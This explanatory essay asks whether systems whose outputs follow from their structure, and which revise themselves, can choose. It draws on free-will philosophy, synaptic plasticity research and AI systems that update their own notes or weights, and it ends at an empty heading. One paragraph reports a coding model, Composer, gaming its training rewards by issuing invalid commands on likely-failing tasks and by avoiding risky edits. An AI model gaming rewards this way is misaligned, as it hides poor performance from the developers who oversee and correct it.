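# Can a system that revises itself, and whose outputs are determined by its structure, be said to choose?

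## What is being asked, and what do its terms mean?

Most philosophers use "free will" to mean a kind of control that agents have over their own actions. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether anyone could have it in a world where earlier events settle later ones. Learning complicates the dispute. A human brain alters the connections among its cells as the person learns. Training likewise changes the numbers that govern the behaviour of an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. In both, what happens next seems to follow from the system's structure, its present state and whatever reaches it from outside. People and machines therefore both raise the question of whether such a system chooses, and whether its ability to revise itself changes the answer. The question is newer for machines. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, remarks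 that philosophers have discussed at length whether AI systems could be moral agents or have feelings, but have said very little about whether they could have free will.

Four cases make the question concrete. A thermostat switches the heating on. A chess program plays a knight move. A language-model agent, meaning a text-generating network with access to tools such as a web browser, books the 9:10 train and passes over the 10:40. A person with the same timetable books the 9:10 too. Ordinary English allows that each of them "picked" something. The reasoning that ties the person to the machines runs as follows:

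1. What a person's brain does next follows from its structure, together with its present state and its input.
2. A brain revises that structure as it learns.
3. People nevertheless choose.
4. An artificial neural network is like a brain in both respects: its outputs follow from its structure, state and input, and its structure changes with experience.
5. So an artificial network chooses too, or else people do not.

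"Structure" means different things in the two systems. In a brain it is mainly the nerve cells and the synapses, the junctions where one cell acts on the next. A nerve cell takes in signals from other cells and, when their combined effect is strong enough, sends a brief electrical pulse down a fibre. The pulse affects other cells at synapses, usually by releasing a chemical. Some synapses make the receiving cell more likely to send a pulse and others make it less likely, with varying strength. Those strengths change with experience, which neuroscientists call synaptic plasticity.

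An artificial neural network has the general outline of a biological one but leaves out most of the biology. Each of its units takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and applies a fixed rule to the total. For example, if a unit receives 1 and 0.5, its weights are 2 and −3, and its rule passes on a positive total and turns a negative one into zero, then the total is 2 − 1.5 and the unit passes on 0.5. If the second weight were −5, the total would be −0.5 and the same input would yield zero. Training normally changes the weights but not the architecture, which consists of the units, the connections between them and the operations they perform.

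### Where the argument is open to dispute

Premise 1 is an empirical claim about brains, and nobody has fully established it. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, earlier states do not determine everything that happens later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives this as the main reason few philosophers now argue against free will from universal determinism. It also cites the determinist Ted Honderich, who replies that cause and effect may still hold for ordinary choices and brain activity even if there is chance among particles.

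Premise 2 is biologically sound, but it is doubtful whether "revises" is the right word. Much of the change in a brain's connections happens without the person intending or noticing it, and a change that merely occurs inside a person may not be something the person did.

Premise 3 has serious opponents, although it looks like common sense. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List sorts their arguments by what they try to rule out: goals (a brain is only a biological machine), alternatives (the past fixed the act) or the causal role of intentions (the brain caused the act and the intention was only a by-product). List replies by appealing to how we explain actions. A passenger asks one taxi driver for Victoria Station and, the next day, asks another for King's Cross, and arrives both times. A physical account of the two journeys would describe two brains and two cars in enormous detail,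 yet might never show what the journeys have in common, which is that each driver understood the request and meant to fulfil it. This is good evidence that people act on intentions, but it is a weaker reply to an opponent who grants the intentions and denies only that anyone deserves blame for them.

Premise 4 describes machines least well. Developers usually fix a language model's weights before releasing it, so the agent that books the train may not make any lasting change to itself as it works. The weights do change during training, but people typically set the target and select much of the material.

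Premises 1 to 3 show at most that determination and self-revision do not stop a person from choosing, not that these features make a person a chooser. A river has both features, since its channel directs the water and the water reshapes the channel, yet nobody concludes that the river chooses its course. So even with all four premises, the argument needs a further one, that a brain has no other feature relevant to choosing that a network lacks. Philosophers have proposed several such features, including sensitivity to reasons, consciousness and life.

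### Determinism, and what people confuse with it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines determinism in terms of the world's state, which is well defined at any given time, and laws of nature that are true at all places and times. The world is deterministic if its state at one time, together with the laws, logically entails every later state.

The definition covers the whole world because influences can arrive from far away. Light from Sirius may catch a woman's eye tonight and keep her outdoors a little longer, and a complete description of the solar system a month ago would not have included that light. So anyone who treats a brain or a computer by itself as a deterministic system must count outside input among the things that fix its next state. Whether determinism holds without exception may also matter less than it seems to. The encyclopedia entry describes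 an imaginary world that runs by deterministic law, except that once in a thousand years, within a vast region of space, a particle appears from nowhere. Determinism would be false in that world, but the person's train booking would very likely be just as settled.

Coercion differs from determinism. Someone who books the 9:10 because a companion threatens them acts against their own will. Determinism, if true, does not override the will in this way, because it accounts for the will as well as the act. Levy (2024), in *Free Will*, reports the compatibilist view that irresistible urges, coercion and brainwashing reduce or eliminate freedom and that "mere causation is nothing like that". Incompatibilists, who hold that determinism would rule out free will, can accept this contrast but object that causes reaching back before a person's birth threaten freedom in a different way.

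Fatalism is the thesis that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. Determinism does not imply this. If a person reads a timetable and then books a ticket, on a deterministic view the reading is one of the causes of the booking, and a misreading could have led to a different ticket.

Prediction is the easiest of these to confuse with determinism, partly because of Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in the early nineteenth century described an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future. But a system can be deterministic even if no real forecaster can predict it, since in chaotic systems tiny differences in the starting state grow into large ones. A system can also be predictable without being deterministic. List dislikes alcoholic drinks and always orders something else, so friends can predict the order, but this gives them no reason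 to think that List had no choice.

The words used to describe determinism have a large effect on how readers judge it. Levy reviews experiments in which Nahmias and colleagues described agents whose decisions were completely caused by their mental states, which were themselves caused by earlier events. A strong majority of participants judged these agents free and responsible. When the description referred to neural events instead of mental states, fewer than 20% did. Nahmias and colleagues suspect that people take descriptions of neurons to mean that the agent's thoughts make no difference. Later statistical modelling by Rose and Nichols suggested instead that people judge the agent unfree first, and that this judgment leads them to believe its thoughts make no difference, so the explanation for the gap is in doubt. Premise 1, which refers to brains and structure, uses the vocabulary that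 drew the lower figure. A reader who finds it persuasive might try rereading it with "beliefs and aims" in place of "structure".

### Three positions on free will

Compatibilism is the view that free choice can exist even if determinism is true. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus held a version of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), he thought that an action is up to you when it results from your own choice, based on how you see the options, and not from outside compulsion. Thomas Hobbes later described freedom as doing what one has the will to do without hindrance. This is too simple as it stands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives the case of a person in a psychotic episode who does what they want, unhindered, under the influence of full hallucinations. Many later compatibilists also require that the action come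 from a mechanism that can recognise reasons and adjust behaviour to them. The person who books the 9:10 would pass that test if, for example, they would have switched to the 10:40 on learning that the 9:10 was cancelled.

Libertarianism about free will (unrelated to the political doctrine) is the view that free choice exists and requires determinism to be false. Its defenders disagree about what, if anything, must cause a free action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* divides them into those who think that free actions need no cause, those who think that the agent's reasons cause the action without guaranteeing it, and those who think that the agent, as distinct from any event in the agent, is the cause. A persistent objection is that undetermined choices seem to be a matter of luck. Suppose someone decides to steal, and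 until that moment there was a real chance that they would decide against it. Then nothing about the person beforehand explains why they decided one way rather than the other, and it is hard to see how they controlled which decision they made. Libertarians have replies, but they must explain how an undetermined choice can be under the person's control.

Free-will scepticism is the view that nobody has the kind of free will that would make them deserve praise or blame. The older form, hard determinism, holds that determinism is true and rules such freedom out. Derk Pereboom's version, hard incompatibilism, doesn't depend on determinism being true. He argues that neither determinism nor the kind of chance that plausible libertarian theories require would give people enough control. He therefore denies what he calls basic desert, which is deserving blame just for having done wrong knowingly,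 whatever good or harm the blaming does. In *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, Caruso and Pereboom still defend practices of holding people responsible that aim at reconciliation and at the moral improvement of wrongdoers. A sceptic of this sort can also agree that a person considered two trains and picked one.

In late 2020 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, surveyed philosophers on their views. Its *Free will* results page records 1,758 respondents, of whom 59.16% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.83% libertarianism and 11.21% "no free will". Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, put other answers at 11.4%. The figures add up to slightly more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one view. The organisers invited 7,685 philosophers, of whom 23% completed the survey. Philosophers outside six mainly English-speaking countries were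 invited only if they published in English. Bourget and Chalmers warn against comparing these headline figures with those of their 2009 survey, which covered a narrower group. Among comparable departments, support for compatibilism rose modestly, from 59.08% in 2009 to 62.81% in 2020.

Under compatibilism, determinism does not rule out choice, but the question of what else a chooser must have remains open. So a majority can accept compatibilism without accepting that networks choose.

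### Four things that "choosing" can mean

In the weakest sense, to choose is to select an output, meaning that one of several possible responses occurs and the input helps determine which. A thermostat, a chess program, a language-model agent and a person all do this, as does almost anything with a switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that agents can be found virtually everywhere if "agency" is defined broadly enough, but that philosophers usually reserve the word for intentional action.

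Acting for a goal requires more. List describes it as acting on beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires, which represent or rank how things should be. List treats it as evidence that a system has such states if explanations that mention them do better than explanations that do not. The thermostat fails this test because a description of its switch explains everything it does, without any need to say that it "believes" the room is too cold and "wants" 20 degrees. List gives the same verdict on the chess program, since one could describe it as a rule that takes each position to exactly one next position. That verdict is less secure, because stating the rule may require mentioning the score that the program maximises, and List concedes in a note that this arguably brings the goal back in. The person clearly acts for a goal. Whether the language-model agent does depends in large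 part on whether it has stable internal states that work as beliefs, which List, following Levinstein and Herrmann, treats as largely an empirical matter.

The dispute over free will is about choosing freely. List proposes that this requires intentional agency (acting for goals), alternative possibilities (different actions open to the agent) and causal control (the agent's aims and beliefs making the difference to what it does). The person's intention to catch the 9:10 has causal control over the booking if they would not have booked it without that intention, and would have booked it again with the same intention in other similar circumstances. List's conditions fit the distinctions that courts draw, such as the one between a planned crime and harm that a sleepwalker causes. They are also fairly undemanding, since they do not require consciousness or that the agent be the ultimate source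 of its own character, a condition many incompatibilists regard as central.

On List's account, moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will. Great apes plausibly have free will in List's sense, but nobody holds them morally responsible. Levy, like many philosophers, instead defines free will as the control a person needs to deserve praise or blame, so on this usage a person has both free will and responsibility or neither. List could therefore say that the person at the timetable has free will, and a sceptic could deny it, without the two disagreeing about anything that happened there.

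The numbered argument holds only if "choose" keeps the same meaning from premise 3 to the conclusion. If it means selecting an output, the conclusion is true but trivial, because the thermostat also chooses in that sense. If it means choosing in a way that deserves blame, sceptics reject premise 3, and List would add that a network without moral understanding could not choose in this way. The version worth testing uses "choose" to mean free choice, which is acting for one's own goals, with alternatives and control.

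## How do brains and artificial neural networks change with experience?

Synapses and artificial weights both change with experience. The change at a synapse depends on chemistry in and around the two cells that meet there. In an artificial network, a training program uses the network's errors to calculate how every weight should change, then updates it. Premise 2 (a brain revises its structure as it learns) and premise 4 (an artificial network is like a brain in this respect) therefore rely on rather different processes, although experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the difference is smaller than neuroscientists used to think.

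### How a synapse grows stronger

Neuroscientists understand the process best in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is important for memory and navigation. When a cell there sends a pulse, its endings release glutamate, the main chemical by which one nerve cell excites another. The glutamate attaches to two kinds of receptor on the receiving cell. AMPA receptors open immediately and let positive charge in, which brings the receiving cell closer to sending a pulse. NMDA receptors mostly let no charge through, because a magnesium ion blocks their channel.

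The plug comes out only when the receiving cell's voltage rises well above its resting level of about −70 millivolts. *Activation of silent synapses driven by emerging technologies* puts the threshold at around −50 to −40 millivolts. One weak input does not raise the voltage that far, but a rapid burst or several inputs arriving together can. Current therefore flows through an NMDA receptor only if the sending cell has just released glutamate and the receiving cell is already active.

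Calcium then enters through the open channel. In *Glutamate Receptors and Synaptic Plasticity in Health and Disease*, Collingridge (2026) describes how the calcium activates an enzyme called CaMKII, which drives more AMPA receptors into the synapse, so the same amount of glutamate has a larger effect. The sending cell may also begin to release more glutamate, and researchers have argued since the 1980s about how much each side of the synapse contributes. For the change to persist, the cell must make new proteins. Neuroscientists call the lasting strengthening of a synapse long-term potentiation and the lasting weakening of one long-term depression.

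Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo discovered long-term potentiation in rabbits in Oslo in the 1960s. They were cautious about whether intact animals use it, because they had produced it with artificial bursts of stimulation. In 1981 Collingridge found that AP5, a new compound that blocks NMDA receptors, prevented potentiation. Richard Morris later blocked the same receptors in the hippocampus of living animals, which impaired both potentiation and the learning of places. Abraham, Bliss and colleagues (2024) report in *Long-term potentiation* that the effect can last at least a year in rats. Collingridge now says there is overwhelming evidence that it underlies many forms of learning. Other synaptic changes are quick and fade, and the neuroscientist Peter Tse has based an account of free will on fast changes at synapses.

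### Signals that gate the change

The fact that cells are active together is, by itself, a poor guide to what is worth learning. In *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018) give the example of a baby who reaches for a bottle and gets it on the third try. Each attempt activates certain cells together, and if that were enough to strengthen the synapses between them, the baby would learn the two failures as thoroughly as the success.

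Many theorists therefore think that joint activity only marks a synapse as a candidate for change. The mark, or eligibility trace, fades within seconds, and the synapse changes only if a further signal arrives before it has gone. Gerstner and colleagues write the rule as:

rate of change of the weight = *e* × *M*

Here *e* is the current strength of the trace and *M* is the further signal, for instance the reward received minus the reward expected. If *M* is zero, the synapse does not change, however active the two cells were. If *M* is negative, a synapse with a positive trace weakens.

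Sho Yagishita and colleagues tested this in the striatum, a region that helps to select actions. They released glutamate onto single spines, the tiny knobs on which many synapses sit, and immediately made the receiving cell fire three times. They repeated this pairing ten times in a second and stimulated fibres that release dopamine, a chemical that often signals an unexpected reward. The spines grew if the dopamine came during the pairing or up to a second later. Dopamine that came before the pairing, or four seconds after it, had no effect. This supports the theory well, because theorists had predicted a window of about a second before anyone measured one.

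The time window and the chemical involved vary between brain regions. In slices of cortex, the brain's outer layer, noradrenaline could strengthen a marked synapse up to five seconds later, and serotonin could weaken one up to two and a half seconds later. Brzosko, Schultz and Paulsen found in *Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine* (2015) that dopamine in the hippocampus could turn a weakening into a strengthening after the event. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) describes another recently discovered mechanism that may let the brain link events several seconds apart.

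Attention may help trigger such signals, according to Gerstner and colleagues. If so, what people attend to influences which of their synapses change, even though they know nothing about the synapses. That would partly answer the worry that plasticity is only something that happens inside a person.

### One unit and two rules

The simplest artificial unit multiplies a single input by a single weight. With a weight of 0.5 and an input of 2, the output is 1.

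A Hebbian rule strengthens connections between units that are active together. It is named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed something similar for nerve cells in 1949. In its simplest form, the rule multiplies the learning rate, the input and the output, and adds the result to the connection's weight. For example, if the weight is 0.5, the learning rate 0.1, the input 2 and the output 1, the rule adds 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2, and the weight becomes 0.7.

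Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, also needs a target. Suppose the target is 3. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Output: 0.5 × 2 = 1.
2. Error: the output minus the target is 1 − 3 = −2. The quantity to reduce is half the square of this, which is 2.
3. Gradient: this is the rate at which that quantity changes as the weight rises. Here it equals the error times the input, −2 × 2 = −4. The minus sign means that a larger weight would reduce the error.
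4. Update: subtract the learning rate times the gradient. 0.5 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.9.

The same input now produces 1.8, which is nearer to 3.

Both rules raised the weight, but only because the target happened to be high. If the target had been 0, gradient descent would have lowered the weight to 0.3, while the Hebbian rule would still have raised it to 0.7. Repetition separates them further. After four rounds with the original target, the Hebbian weight is about 1.92 and the output 3.84, and both keep growing. The other weight is about 1.37 and is settling towards 1.5, the value that gives exactly 3. (Models of real synapses usually include something to restrain this growth, such as a threshold of activity below which the connection weakens.)

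Gradient descent uses the size and direction of the output's error, information that the plain Hebbian rule lacks. The Hebbian rule responds to input and output being active together, which by itself produces no change in gradient descent. If the target had been 1, gradient descent would have made no change, because there was no error to correct, but the Hebbian rule would still have added 0.2. Because the Hebbian rule doesn't use a target, it can pick up regularities when nobody has supplied one.

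A signal like dopamine supplies part of what the Hebbian rule lacks. Multiplying the Hebbian change by a signal of +1 raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.7, while multiplying it by −1 lowers the weight to 0.3. But the signal indicates only whether things went better or worse than expected, not that the output should have been 3.

### From one unit to many

A network with several layers raises a harder problem, because most of its units do not produce the final output. Engineers call this the credit assignment problem. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) compares it to working out which moves won or lost a game of chess.

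Backpropagation solves it by working backwards from the output. Suppose the unit above feeds its output of 1 into a second unit, whose weight is also 0.5. The final output is 0.5, so if the target is 1.5, the error is −1. The gradient for the second weight is the error times that unit's input, −1 × 1 = −1, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight rises to 0.6. For the first weight, the error passes back through the second unit, so the gradient is the error times the second weight times the first unit's input, −1 × 0.5 × 2 = −1, and the first weight also rises to 0.6. The final output is now 0.72.

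The right change to the first weight depends on the second weight, which is further along the network. If the second weight had been −0.5, the first would have had to fall, because a larger signal from the first unit would then have lowered the final output. A computer program can look up the second weight, but there is no obvious way for information about the strength of a later synapse to reach an earlier one.

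Training a language model repeats this arithmetic over billions of weights. In the main stage of training, the network assigns probabilities to possible next words in a text, and the word that actually comes next is the target. In the standard procedure, the network never considers whether to accept a proposed change to itself. Neither does a synapse. If people consider such changes, they must do so at a larger scale, as when someone decides to study.

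### What deliberate practice does to a brain

The best-known evidence at that scale comes from London taxi drivers. To qualify, trainees must learn "the Knowledge", which covers the layout of about 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross station and thousands of places of interest. This typically takes three to four years. Earlier studies had found that licensed drivers had more grey matter (tissue rich in nerve-cell bodies) at the back of the hippocampus than other people did. Those studies did not establish whether the learning had enlarged this region or whether people who already had a large one tended to become drivers.

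Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, scanned 79 male trainee London taxi drivers at the start of their training, along with 31 men who were not training. They found no significant differences in brain structure or memory at that point between the trainees who would later qualify, those who would not, and the comparison group. Three to four years later, they rescanned 39 trainees who had qualified, 20 who had failed or given up, and all 31 men in the comparison group. Grey matter at the back of the hippocampus had increased on both sides of the brain in the trainees who qualified. Neither of the other groups showed a significant change anywhere in the brain.

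The new drivers were also worse than the comparison group at redrawing a complicated figure from memory after half an hour, although they had not been worse when their training began. Learning the streets may have weakened this kind of memory.

This is much better evidence than a single comparison between drivers and other people, the design of most of the taxi-driver research that *Occupational Neuroplasticity in the Human Brain* reviews. But nobody assigned the men to qualify or fail, so the study was not an experiment. Those who qualified had studied about 35 hours a week, compared with 17 for those who did not, so the groups differed in practice as well as success. Woollett and Maguire also acknowledge that the successful trainees may have had a genetic predisposition to plasticity. In that case practice could still have caused the growth, but only in some people.

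There are also statistical reasons for caution. The published analysis compares brains before and after training separately for each group. A change that is significant among 39 people but not among 20 does not by itself establish that the groups changed by different amounts. The article also reports that the increase was visible in every qualified trainee, but it measured this at points in the brain chosen because the group's increase was greatest there. Choosing points this way makes an effect look more uniform than it may be.

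The scans also cannot show what changed in the tissue. An ordinary MRI scan measures signals from small blocks of tissue, each containing many cells. The extra volume might come from new synapses, branching nerve fibres, new nerve cells or the supporting cells around them, and Woollett and Maguire say that their method cannot distinguish among these. The findings make it likely that years of demanding study can alter an adult's brain, but they do not show that long-term potentiation occurred in the taxi drivers.

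The trainees had decided to learn the streets, and many later gave up for reasons such as money or family obligations. None of them needed to know that they had a hippocampus. If this is self-revision, it is indirect, because a person chooses an activity and the activity changes the brain.

### Does the brain use anything like backpropagation?

For decades the usual view was that brains do not learn by backpropagation. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists the standard objections: backpropagation needs coordination across the whole network, communication over long distances, and return connections whose strengths match the forward ones. Pulses normally travel in one direction along a nerve fibre, so the error signal would need a separate path back. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) adds that a network must finish its forward calculation before the backward one can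 start, and must store the activity of every unit in the meantime.

An experiment on mice has weakened part of this case. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for error signals tailored to individual cells. When an animal learns an ordinary skill, nobody knows which cells should become more active and which less, so the researchers connected eight to ten cells in each mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group of these cells turned the pattern towards a rewarded angle, and activity in the other group turned it away. According to MIT, where the team worked, the mice learned to control the pattern within a week.

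The researchers recorded activity in the cells' dendrites, the branches that receive input, and compared it with activity near the cell body. While the error was shrinking, dendritic signals were relatively strong in the cells that helped and weak in the cells that hindered. While the error was growing, the pattern reversed. A single signal broadcast to all the cells would have moved both groups in the same direction. When the researchers suppressed the dendritic signals, the mice learned less well.

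This is the most direct evidence so far that cortical cells receive individual feedback, but it does not show backpropagation. The signals depended on whether the error was rising or falling, whereas in standard backpropagation they depend on the error itself. They were also weak. A statistical classifier using the dendritic signals could predict whether a trial would succeed only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Francioni and colleagues leave open whether the signals alter synapses or only help the mouse steer from moment to moment. Suppressing them would harm performance in either case.

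Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, studied the synapse itself. Their hypothesis is that the brain first predicts what is about to happen and then receives the outcome, within about a fifth of a second. If each synapse responds to the change in activity between those two moments, the result approximates backpropagation, and no separate network is needed to carry errors back. The rule they tested is:

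change in weight = (*x* × *y* at the outcome) − (*x* × *y* at the prediction)

where *x* and *y* are the activities of the sending and receiving cells. If both rise from 1 to 2, the change is 4 − 1 = 3. If both fall from 2 to 1 it is −3, and if both stay at 2 it is zero. A plain Hebbian rule would predict the greatest strengthening when both stay high.

The team drove cells in slices of mouse hippocampus through each of these patterns. Rising activity increased the synaptic response to 1.42 times its starting size, and falling activity reduced it to 0.73 times. Steady activity, low or high, produced no significant change. These results fit the team's rule and, in these conditions, exclude the plain Hebbian one. The new rule is still Hebbian in the broad sense that Gerstner and colleagues use, since it also depends only on the activity of the two cells. The mice were about two weeks old, and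 the hypothesis is mainly about the cortex rather than the hippocampus. The team also supplied the "prediction" and the "outcome" artificially, so the experiment cannot show that a working brain delivers them to the right synapses.

Other parts of the brain may learn without calculating a gradient. *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning* (Kornfeld, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a theory of how this happens in the region where zebra finches learn their song. In the theory, one set of fibres introduces random variations, another signals the current moment in the song, and dopamine signals whether the result was an improvement. A synapse strengthens when all three signals coincide, so the bird learns by trial and error. The theory predicted that the timing fibres would connect mainly to spines, where a synapse can keep its own trace, and that the variation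 fibres would favour the shaft of the dendrite, from which their effect can spread. About 79% of the timing fibres' synaptic area was on spines, compared with 47% for the variation fibres. A simulation based on the anatomy learned when a variation fibre connected to the shaft and failed when it connected to a single spine. The wiring therefore fits the theory, but the study did not observe synapses changing as a bird learned.

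Simulations have weakened the old objections. In *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) modelled a cortex in which some cells carry information and others carry errors. Their model approximates backpropagation with changes that are local to each synapse, and it learns continuously, without separate forward and backward phases. University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026) describes how distant synapses could use random fluctuations in activity to match their strengths, which addresses the need for matching return connections. These models show that a brain could do something close to backpropagation, but not that it does.

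On present evidence, some cortical cells probably receive their own error signals, and some synapses follow a rule that would suit backpropagation. Nobody has shown the two working together, and evidence from songbirds suggests that different brain regions may learn in different ways. Artificial networks could also be made to resemble brains. Dvořák, in *Mozek se organizuje sám, vědci proto učí stejnému principu i umělou inteligenci*, reports an MIT study from October 2026 in which randomly connected artificial units organised themselves by simple local rules, one of them Hebbian, and performed comparably to conventionally trained networks at tasks such as classifying images.

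If Jang and colleagues' hypothesis holds for the cortex, brains would resemble language models in another way, because both would learn by predicting what comes next, with the actual outcome as the target. However, a brain can affect what comes next by moving the body, whereas a language model's predictions during its main training don't change the text that follows.

| | Brain | Artificial network that learns by backpropagation | How alike? |
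|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Mainly the strength of synapses, but also which synapses exist | The weights, normally within a fixed architecture | Broadly alike |
| Timing | Activity marks a synapse, and a further signal may act seconds later; lasting storage needs new proteins | The weights change after a forward calculation and then a backward one | Different in standard training, though both can link a change to earlier activity |
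| Locality | Activity of the two cells, often with a broadcast signal such as dopamine; some cortical cells probably receive individual signals | Each change depends on the error at the output and on weights further on | Different in the classic account, less so in recent work |
| Source of the error signal | Reward, surprise and perhaps failed predictions | A target or score that the training procedure supplies, such as the next word of a text | Partly alike, since the outcome of a prediction can serve as the target in both |
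| Learning during use | Continues throughout life | Usually stops before release, though some systems continue and a few help to direct their own updates | Usually different |

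## Which AI systems revise themselves, and which are revised by others?

Most language models stop learning before they are released to the public. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI systems at the company, gives part of the reason: people trust a system that works the same from day to day, and a model that kept learning might come to behave differently for different users. New training can also erase what a model already knows, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Fixed weights were still normal in November 2026, when Fan, He and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that developers train a language model once and then freeze it. The paper reports that they got a model to edit its own weights.

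A system revises itself when its own activity helps change its lasting way of responding. This definition is broad enough to include even ordinary training.

### Ordinary training

In the main stage of training, a language model contributes only its predictions, and the training program calculates each update from the errors in them. The model contributes more in a later stage, reinforcement learning, where it produces whole answers and a scoring procedure rewards some of them. Each update then makes answers like the rewarded ones more likely. The model generates much of its own training material in this stage, but people decide what earns a reward.

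Cursor revises Composer, its model for writing computer code, unusually often. It says most other providers release a new model only every few months. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. The company collects billions of words and word fragments from people's sessions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. It then calculates new weights, tests the result, and releases it if nothing important has got worse. In one comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Even at this pace, the weights change only between versions, not while a version is answering someone.

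Composer's behaviour has sometimes pushed this process in a direction nobody at Cursor wanted. The company at first discarded any training example in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer was never penalised for these commands and learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. The engineers changed the rewards each time.

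So a system's outputs can help to produce an update while people remain in charge of the revision. We can distinguish contributing to a revision from being in charge of it by asking who sets the goal, who proposes the change, who tests it, and who can reject it. Cursor sets the goal by defining the reward, a training program works out the change, and Cursor tests the result and decides whether to release it. Composer supplies the behaviour that the training process works on, but controls none of these steps.

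Other systems do more of the work themselves. They fall into four grades:

1. **Context only.** The weights stay fixed, and only the text that the model is working from changes.
2. **Notes and skills.** The system writes something down and rereads it later.
3. **Self-written updates.** The system produces the data or instructions for changing its own weights.
4. **Rewritten code.** The system changes the program it runs on, or the procedure by which it learns.

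*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes a system by a pair, (θ, *s*), where θ stands for the weights and *s* for everything else the system keeps, such as its memory, skills and code. A system changes *s* when it writes notes or skills, and θ when it writes its own weight updates. Rewriting its code changes *s*, and can also change θ if the new code trains the network. A higher grade therefore does not always include the lower ones. For example, the best-known system that rewrites its own code does not change its weights.

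### Context only

A model's context is the text available to it as it produces its next word, including the user's request, any documents, and whatever the model has written so far. Each new word depends on the model's fixed weights and its context, and then becomes part of the context. In-context learning is a change in a model's answers caused by examples or information in its context. If a user shows a model three product reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" and then a fourth without a label, the model will usually label it, though no weight has changed. If the user corrects the label, the correction becomes part of the context and can affect the next answer.

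For *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) chose short factual passages that their model could understand fully when they were in its context. Without the passage, the model answered only 32.7% of the questions correctly. In-context learning can also fail completely. When the team gave a much smaller model worked examples of some visual puzzles, it solved none of the new ones.

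A change that disappears with the context is hardly self-revision in the sense defined above, although the distinction is less clear when an agent works in one session for days. The user usually sets the goal, supplies much of the text and can undo everything by starting a new session. Normally nobody tests the change.

### Notes and skills

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, describe an early agent that kept what it learned. Voyager played Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools, by sending requests to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model. It repeated the following loop:

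1. GPT-4 proposes a task, given the agent's situation, its past successes and failures, and a standing instruction to discover as many diverse things as possible.
2. The software retrieves the five stored skills most relevant to the task. Each skill is a short program with a description.
3. GPT-4 writes a new program, which may call on the old ones.
4. The program runs in the game, and any error messages go back to GPT-4 for another attempt.
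5. A second instance of GPT-4 judges whether the task has succeeded and, if not, suggests what to fix.
6. A successful program joins the library. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of requests, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. Its library mattered most for difficult tasks. Voyager made diamond tools in one run out of three with the library and in none without it, though three runs are too few to establish much. A test in a new world gives better evidence. Voyager made a golden sword there in all three runs under each condition, taking an average of 18 rounds with the library and 30 without it.

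The stored skills also worked in a different agent. AutoGPT had failed at every task in the new world, but when the researchers gave it Voyager's library, it made a compass in two attempts out of three. Voyager's learning therefore consisted of programs that another system could use.

The researchers set the overall goal in the standing instruction, but GPT-4 chose the particular tasks. When the researchers replaced its choices with random tasks, the number of items fell by 93%. GPT-4 also wrote the changes, and its second instance could reject them. The second instance made mistakes, and once failed to recognise that spider string in the inventory meant the agent had beaten a spider.

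Agents now keep notes outside games as well, and some revise them between sessions. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a process called "dreaming", in which the company's model Claude organises and corrects its notes. TecnoAndroid's *Claude e il dreaming* points out that this leaves the weights unchanged. According to The Decoder, a user starts the process and chooses which past sessions to include. Claude then builds a new set of notes and leaves the old set intact, so the user can go back to it.

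Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) reports that Anthropic tried this in the video game Pokémon Red. Claude had to cross a cave system from west to east, but had recorded that a building at the western entrance was on the eastern side. Each time it left the building, its notes implied that it had already crossed. With the faulty note, it fell from the same ledge three times and went back to the previous town. Anthropic then ran the dreaming process on the same notes. Claude compared them with its session log, corrected the entry, and reached the city beyond the cave in just under 2,000 steps. This is one episode, but it isolates the effect of the note well.

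Another of Anthropic's comparisons is harder to interpret. The older Sonnet 3.7 had filled 413 files after about 10,000 steps and won one of the game's badges, while Fable 5, from June 2026, had written ten files and won four badges. Anthropic credits Fable 5's habit of recording only information that would not appear in the game again. But Fable 5 is also much more capable and would probably have played better whichever way it took notes.

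### Self-written updates

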